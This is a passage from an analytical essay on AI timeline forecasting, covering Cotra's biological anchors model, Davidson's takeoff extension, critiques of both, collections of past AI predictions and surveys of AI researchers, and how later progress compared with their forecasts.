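The last term, the effective horizon length, is how long the trainer must wait to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The wait is very short for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company if the only useful feedback is whether the company succeeds. Cotra thought this was the most uncertain number in the report and let it range from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years).

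The genome anchor uses the same calculation with a horizon of years, but gives the model only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. Training is meant to play the part of evolution, which shaped a genome that in turn shapes a brain that learns.

| Anchor | Median R, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
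| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | No median | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. The economist David Roodman, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, objected to mixing frameworks that contradict one another. R can't be both the computation of one childhood and the computation of all evolution. The weights therefore express how much Cotra believed each framework, and averaging the frameworks doesn't cancel errors the way averaging repeated measurements would.

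### Spending, prices and algorithms

Cotra expected developers to increase spending on the largest training runs rapidly until 2025, then double it every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

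For algorithms, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the required computation halved every 16 months. The only other systematic work she knew of was Grace's survey of six fields. She relied on the researcher Paul Christiano's reading of it, that the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, with efficiency doubling every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, and that nobody could directly optimise the training of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main input.

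The model gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chances for early dates because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated them for late dates because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Other people's inputs could produce quite different results. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with values from entrants in a forecasting tournament, the model gave only about 35% by 2070.

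In August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her own median forecast from 2050 to 2040. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and discussion, and less to events.

### Davidson's extension

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built a more detailed version, which he summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady rate whatever AI can do. Davidson made progress depend on research effort, and let AI systems add to that effort as they became able to do more of the work. In his model, each doubling of software effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and investors raise their spending as fast as they can once AI can do a noticeable share of economic tasks.

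One input to the model is how much harder it is to automate everything than to automate a little. Davidson estimated that an AI able to do all economic tasks would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than one able to do 20% of them, and that getting from 1% to 20% would take another two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected the climb from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The feedback from AI to research brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

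### The inputs against the data

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast and concluded that its assumptions had mostly held up, that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and that one bad estimate, for algorithmic progress, explained most of the difference. His numbers come from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a review of Davidson's model that replaced the original inputs with measurements by Epoch AI.

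Alexander gives 3.6 as both the actual yearly growth of physical compute and the forecast yearly growth of effective compute. He writes that developers had 3.6 times more computation available each year and used it 3.0 times more efficiently, which made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. He also writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. Crox gives neither 3.6 nor 10.7. In his review, the original model's effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's data imply about twelvefold.

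Cotra's own inputs also give a figure closer to 2.5 than to 3.6. She has spending doubling every two years, which is 1.41-fold growth a year, and prices halving every 2.5 years, which is a 1.32-fold improvement a year. Her range for algorithms is 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold, so the product of the three is between 2.3 and 2.6. She expected spending to grow faster before 2025, so 3.6 might be about right for those early years, but it is too high for the decades in which she expected transformative AI to arrive.

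| Input, growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Measured by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | Very slow | 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Increased |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | About 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | About 12-fold |

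Cotra's estimate of how fast hardware prices would fall closely matches the recent pace for GPUs. Her spending figure is harder to judge from this table because it covers the years after 2025, and the measurements cover earlier years. She did foresee the rapid rise in spending before then, which few people in 2020 expected.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. Alexander attributes this to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019 and progress was faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve. That fits Gundlach's finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Even without Cotra's downward adjustment, the AlexNet rate would have been 1.7-fold a year, well short of threefold.

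The threefold figure is uncertain, since Ho later gave a best guess of tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. Cotra's 1.3 to 1.4 is below that whole range, so we can be confident that her estimate was too low, but much less confident about how far off it was.

### How much each error mattered

A simplified example shows how the growth rate affects the date. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 took 10^23 FLOP, roughly the figure for GPT-3, a transformative model needs 10^35 FLOP, and effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. Closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude then takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

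| Yearly growth, g | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Davidson's settings, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 | The forecast, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 | The outcome, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 | The outcome, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

Neither Cotra nor Davidson calculated dates this way. Both models limit how far spending can rise, and Cotra's uses a wide distribution for R instead of one number. But the example is enough to test whether a single input caused the error. Davidson's 2.5 is the product of about 1.9 for physical compute and 1.3 for algorithms, while the measured 12 is the product of 4 and 3. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 5.8-fold growth and closes the gap in 16 years. Correcting only physical compute gives 5.2-fold growth and closes it in 17. Alexander is right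 that correcting algorithmic progress would have removed most of the error in the date, but so would correcting physical compute.

Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers go in. Crox's review shows that it takes more than that:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
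| A lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date in Crox's summary is an average over several scenarios, which range from 2026 in the most aggressive to 2035 in the most conservative. His lower training requirement brings the date forward more than his growth rates do, and it does not come from algorithmic progress. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then applied Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation and arrived at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure.

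His evidence for the 2.5% was indirect. On a set of research engineering problems from METR, the best systems of the time scored about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours. Crox admits that the percentage is hard to ground in data. His conclusion is fairly insensitive to that guess, since using 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement only to about 5 × 10^32. It depends more on the six orders of magnitude, for which he had no new evidence. The aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every economic task by the end of 2026, is now very unlikely, because people still have to direct most of the work even at AI companies.

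So far, only Cotra's lifetime anchor has been partly tested. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is above her median for the lifetime anchor. No transformative model appeared, so her decision to give that anchor only 5% weight looks sound. At the measured rates, effective compute would reach the next anchor, 10^32 FLOP, in about 2028.

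### Brains and unknown methods

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was largely an attack on Cotra's report. In his view, the date of AI depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computation they would need at each level of knowledge. People have graphs only for the available computation. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

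A defender of the anchors would say that the brain supplies the missing number. Yudkowsky answers that a machine built on different principles could need far less computation. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever the brain does in half a second it must do in about a hundred successive steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A computer can perform billions of steps in sequence. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but adding more slow parts in parallel can't in general speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. He adds that the brain uses roughly half a million times the minimum energy physically needed for its computing, and he sees no reason to expect its "software", which evolved much later than its cells, to be any closer to ideal.

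This is a convincing argument that intelligence doesn't require 10^15 FLOP/s, but it is much weaker evidence about timing. An efficient design can exist without anyone finding it soon, and developers so far have used more computation than a human brain would perform in a lifetime at Carlsmith's central figure.

Cotra's supporters could accept much of it. Epoch AI notes that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the year when it becomes affordable works as a "soft upper bound" on the date. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, took a similar view in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), regarding the model as a tool for informing a forecast and not expecting it to produce a complete one. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he had called it the most informative forecast available but counted its many uncertain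 assumptions against it. An upper bound should be later than one's best guess, which is in some tension with Cotra's decision to round the model's median and adopt it as her own.

Yudkowsky also appealed to the track record. "Platt's Law" is the quip that forecasters always put AI thirty years in the future, and Cotra's 2020 report fit this pattern by naming 2050. Karnofsky replied that the comparison with earlier brain-based forecasts did little to undermine the report. He was right that the comparison is weak, because one of Yudkowsky's main examples of failure is a 2010 date he attributes to Moravec, which *Mind Children* doesn't support, and the dates given in most other forecasts of this kind haven't arrived yet.

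Besides calling the date unknowable, Yudkowsky thought Cotra's forecast was too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 summary of his essay. Her model allowed for steady improvement in algorithms but not for a change of paradigm, such as the move from hand-written logical rules to learning from data. Such a change could make AI much easier to build within a few years. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would keep looking for better ones and would probably find them first. That reasoning implies an earlier date than Cotra's whether or not existing methods turn out to be enough.

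### Moore's law and fixed rates

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the anchors were a distraction. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, it eventually becomes affordable to do almost anything, even rerun evolution, so most of the result follows from the assumption that Moore's law continues. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful for estimating when computation will be cheap enough.

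With Cotra's inputs, the price of computation halves twelve times between 2020 and 2050, which makes it about 4,000 times cheaper, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. That is slightly less than a third of the gap in the simplified example, so by this rough check nostalgebraist overstated the point for dates before 2050. The point is stronger for later dates, because spending stops growing faster than the economy once it reaches Cotra's ceiling. Spending may hit practical limits before then. Crox calculated that training compute could keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, after which the data centres for the next generation of models would cost nearly $1 trillion. If AI hasn't become transformative by then, progress will have to depend more on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

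In passing, nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more important criticism.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related complaint about how Cotra handled uncertainty. She gave R a very wide distribution but used a single value for how fast prices fell and another for how fast algorithms improved. He thought this made the forecast overconfident, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, though he had two more years of data. The simplified example supports his criticism. Even if R were known to be exactly 10^35, growth rates between 2.5-fold and twelvefold would put the date anywhere from 2031 to 2050, and a model that treats the growth rate as known omits that uncertainty.

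Cotra tried to guard against this by saying which inputs mattered most and giving readers a tool for changing them. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, which varies each input over its plausible range and records the effect, might have shown how much the forecast depended on the input she had researched least.

### One bad number or a bad method

Alexander found it encouraging that Cotra's 2020 model, with two inputs corrected, gives roughly the dates that well-informed people give in 2026. He also defended the anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that a model with only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same result.

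Three days later, a critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the method was at fault. Rough estimates can work very well when each input is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of between four and five. But nobody in 2020 had reason to think any estimate of R was within a factor of two of the truth, or even a factor of a thousand. The critic thought the anchor made mostly of nematodes showed that the process producing the estimates was no longer connected to its subject. The critic compared Cotra to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but assigns a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to a gift of alien technology. The two absurdities might cancel out in the average, but they would be a reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

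Crox's review supports the critic on this point, since lowering the training requirement alone moved Davidson's date by eight years. A wrong value for R can matter as much as a wrong growth rate. But the critic's comparison is too harsh on the middle of Cotra's range, because the neural network anchors used measured scaling laws and received most of the weight in her forecast.

Alexander's test of the anchors doesn't work very well either. He says AI has already passed the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because METR finds that models can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the delay before the trainer gets useful feedback. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, and these models can do tasks that last far longer than a word, so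 the short-horizon anchor could still turn out to be right.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected had already happened. The critic argued that it had at least partly happened in 2024, when developers began training models to compute for longer before answering. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. Alexander accepted that the trend had a kink but thought it too small to count as a paradigm shift. Others added that as answers get longer, they soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can push the technique.

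If longer answers helped about as much as ten times more training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for the early models, they closed one of the twelve orders of magnitude in the simplified example. That shortens the wait by two and a half years at Cotra's growth rate and by less than one at the measured rate. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to make calculations about training compute irrelevant, but this technique didn't, because it builds on large trained models. Alexander has the better case here, but his position is hard to refute, because anyone can count a new method as faster algorithmic progress after the fact. Ho's tenfold estimate already includes some of the training that makes long answers useful.

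A reader of Alexander's post suggested another explanation, that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander doubted this because she had so few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The reader pointed out that she had room to choose elsewhere, since she shortened her forecast in 2022 by changing several other parts of the model. Neither argument establishes what she would have done.

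Both sides judge Cotra's forecast by what people now expect, since no transformative model exists yet. She gave a 10% chance of one by 2031. If one arrives by then, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor but only a single result. Yudkowsky's prediction can't be scored the same way. In a passage that Martin Randall quotes, he says he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities and calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He said that AI would come sooner than Cotra's model implied, and any date before about 2050 would prove him right.

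## Collections of past predictions and surveys of experts

Most of the forecasts discussed so far are famous, and a forecast can become famous for being bold or for coming true. To get a fairer sample, some researchers have collected every dated prediction of AI they could find in the literature. Others have asked large numbers of experts the same questions.

### Ninety-five dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for a machine with thinking abilities comparable to a person's.

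To compare the dates, Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some forecasters had dated only something short of human-level AI, or something beyond it, and he left those dates unchanged because the list held roughly equal numbers of each. Other cases needed judgement. Vinge's "within thirty years", written in 1993, would become 2008 if read as a range and 2023 if read as a deadline.

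The forecasters disagreed widely, often by fifty years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years, even without the dates after 2100. The one regularity was that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Since these predictions spanned sixty years, most of those 34 had to be wrong. Researchers may choose such dates because they make their work sound relevant but fall too late to embarrass them.

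Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that point, about 17% would have fallen that close. The predictions therefore show almost no sign of the tendency.

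One of Armstrong and Sotala's categories, "Moore's law hence AI", covers hardware forecasts, including those that count the brain's neurons or synapses instead of its operations per second. They object that such forecasts work only if steady work can produce AI without new insights, and that forecasters often don't show that it can, which leaves out the software premise. Bostrom's 1998 paper is one of their examples, which is a little unfair because he argued separately about software. Armstrong and Sotala did not check whether predictions of this type differed from the rest.

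Their most striking claim was that experts' predictions differed little from other people's. They attributed 62 of the predictions to experts and 33 to others. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the others, and graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. This fitted psychologists' finding that experts do well at repetitive tasks in which they soon learn whether they were right. Nobody who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets that kind of feedback.

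They saw the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which kept most long-range predictions out of the comparison.

### The misread column

The claim about experts came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record which forecasters were experts. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had reported as expert. Both men agreed that there had been an error.

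The label seems to have covered experts who offered a hunch without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a layperson. Moravec, Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good all appear in both groups, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was classed as a non-expert, and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

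Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by the kind of person who had made each prediction:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse. Even so, the groups' predictions look different, which contradicts the claim that experts and laypeople predict alike. The table also does not show that experts predict better, since it compares the groups' expectations and not their accuracy. AGI researchers were the most optimistic group. They may know more than the others, but people who expect AI soon are also more likely to go into AGI research.

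The other findings did not depend on the faulty column. Forecasters still disagree by decades, and their predicted dates still do not cluster near the end of their own lives. According to Armstrong, every group except "everyone else" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though only about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers chose dates in that range.

### Who made the predictions, and whether they said it

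The 95 predictions also provide less evidence than 95 independent ones would. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The collection probably also misses many cautious researchers, because someone who thinks AI is a long way off has little reason to publish a date for it.

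Some of the most quoted predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Armstrong and Sotala later included the article's author, the journalist Brad Darrach, among their experts.

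Minsky later recalled that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not confirm that Minsky held this view in 1970, since the earliest record he found of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981.

Another favourite is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face dealings with other people, and some kinds of problem solving, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

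Other early predictions were as bold as they are reputed to be. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at all intellectual work, to about 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Minsky undisputedly wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

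According to Muehlhauser, this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial problems. The common story that researchers keep promising human-level AI and failing to deliver it is therefore based largely on the period from 1956 to 1973.

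Credentials did not help anyone judge the predictions of that period either. Armstrong and colleagues compare the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, with the criticism that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1965. The Dartmouth organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Several of them had designed computers or programming languages, and nobody at the time had a better claim to expertise. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted them over Dreyfus, who had no background in computing. But Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he identified good reasons why, including the ambiguity of ordinary language. He went too far in suggesting that digital computers might be close to their limits.

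### Grading Kurzweil

A forecaster who makes many dated predictions can be marked on the ones that have come due, which gets around some of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, each of whom worked through the statements in a random order. Since Kurzweil had evidently picked 2009 as a round ten years ahead, the volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments:

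| Rating | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |

One volunteer rated all 172 statements and supplied nearly a third of the assessments, but averaging the results by volunteer changed them by only about one percentage point. A second group, recruited through a website, did not rate the statements in random order. It was harsher than the first and rated 57% false or weakly false.

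Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's score of 42% correct was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would be combining idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the brain's hardware capacity. But nobody ran the same test on another forecaster's predictions from 1999, so we don't know what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got. Kurzweil rated his own record much higher, and reviews that he commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential trends deserved more attention than his personal judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his mistakes.

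Armstrong later repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. More than thirty volunteers assessed about a hundred statements, and this time they rated more than half false. Kurzweil had made both sets of predictions by extending trends and guessing their social effects, so the difference suggests that this method works noticeably worse over twenty years than over ten.

### Polls of researchers

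Surveys avoid the problem that people with unusual opinions are the most likely to publish them. The earliest one Muehlhauser found is from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The scientists were apparently not asked how confident they were.

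More than half of the respondents therefore wrongly expected human-level AI by 2022, while the 42% have been right so far. As a group, the respondents were far more cautious than the public statements of the time suggest. Armstrong and colleagues take the poll, a single data point, as a hint that experts who publish predictions differ from the mainstream of their fields.

Muehlhauser knew of no further survey of this kind until 2005. Four groups of experts who answered a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The largest surveys began in 2016, when Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They also asked some of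 the researchers when every occupation would become fully automatable.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions should have nearly the same answer. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Yet researchers in the 2016 survey put full automation of occupations 77 years after machines could do every task, and the gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. The second question came at the end of a list of particular occupations, which may have led people to think of jobs that are hard to automate. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many of the respondents spent their days on computer vision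 or robot arms and may never have thought about the question. The wording of a question can easily sway someone without a settled opinion.

Another change of wording affected the answers. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2016 the first method produced a 50% chance that AI could do a certain image-recognition task by 2020, while the second produced a 50% chance by 2026.

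The headline dates also depend on how the organisers combined the answers. For the 2023 question about every task, AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each of 1,714 responses, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%, so 2047 isn't simply the median researcher's answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and reports a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore support "50% by 2047" or "20% by 2048", depending on whether the question about occupations is included.

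The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The organisers had also expanded the survey from two conferences to six, and the new respondents may account for some of the change. On this question, at least, researchers did not keep predicting that AI was the same number of years away, contrary to Platt's Law.

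The results of all these surveys depend on who answers. Only 21% of those invited took part in 2016 and 17% in 2022, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about the field. Who is invited probably matters more. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional with views common in the AI safety community.

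*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and proven forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The panel's definition required AI to beat the top tenth of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date three years earlier for a harder standard, in which AI does every task more cheaply than people. Lee contrasts the panel's forecast with a prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* that reads only "AGI 2027", which nobody will be able to mark right or wrong because it doesn't define AGI.

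### Milestones that came early and late

Grace's respondents also predicted when AI would reach 32 narrower achievements, many of which have now happened. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 with the help of judges. The table lists some of these achievements, with the median year predicted in each survey.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
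| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
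| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 group did well at first sight. By Alexander's count, they had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 group did badly. They expected AI to master poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten human players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019.

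They made the same mistake about two other milestones that AI had already reached. About three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 group expected and none that arrived later. None could have been late yet, because he was grading in 2023 and the group's earliest median date was 2024. The early arrivals are more telling, because the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. A well-calibrated group should average about three such surprises among 32 milestones.

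Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If they did only that, every predicted date would have slipped by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they stuck to their earlier dates, there would have been no slip. The median slip was three years. This habit could make the 2016 group look prescient and the 2022 group look foolish even if neither knew much more than the other.

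Mathematics produced the largest errors. More than 1,000 researchers answered a newer round of the survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 28 years before that date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 81% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

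The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

### Correcting for past errors

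No single adjustment would correct past forecasts, because early forecasters expected human-level AI too soon and many recent ones have expected progress too late. In 1962, Good allowed 16 years for something that has not happened in 64, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least four. Researchers in 2022 allowed four to ten years for milestones that took about three months, so their estimates were too long by a factor of 16 or more. Adding years to the 2022 forecasts to correct for the errors of the 1960s would have made them worse.

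The two sets of errors also differ in subject, since Good predicted machines that would surpass people at everything and the recent surprises involve particular skills. A researcher could be too pessimistic about mathematics and still too optimistic about human-level AI, which also requires the skills that machines acquire last. The surveys' dates for human-level AI have not arrived, so nobody knows whether they are too early or too late.

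Some recent forecasts have been about right, and others too fast. Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 exercise were about right on benchmark scores, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The same organisation's scenario *AI 2027* was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

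Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests why no fixed correction to forecasts works. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed again, the same forecasts would have been too high. He offers a correction for the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. But that correction is based on eighteen months of data, and his other evidence suggests that researchers' forecasts need the opposite one.

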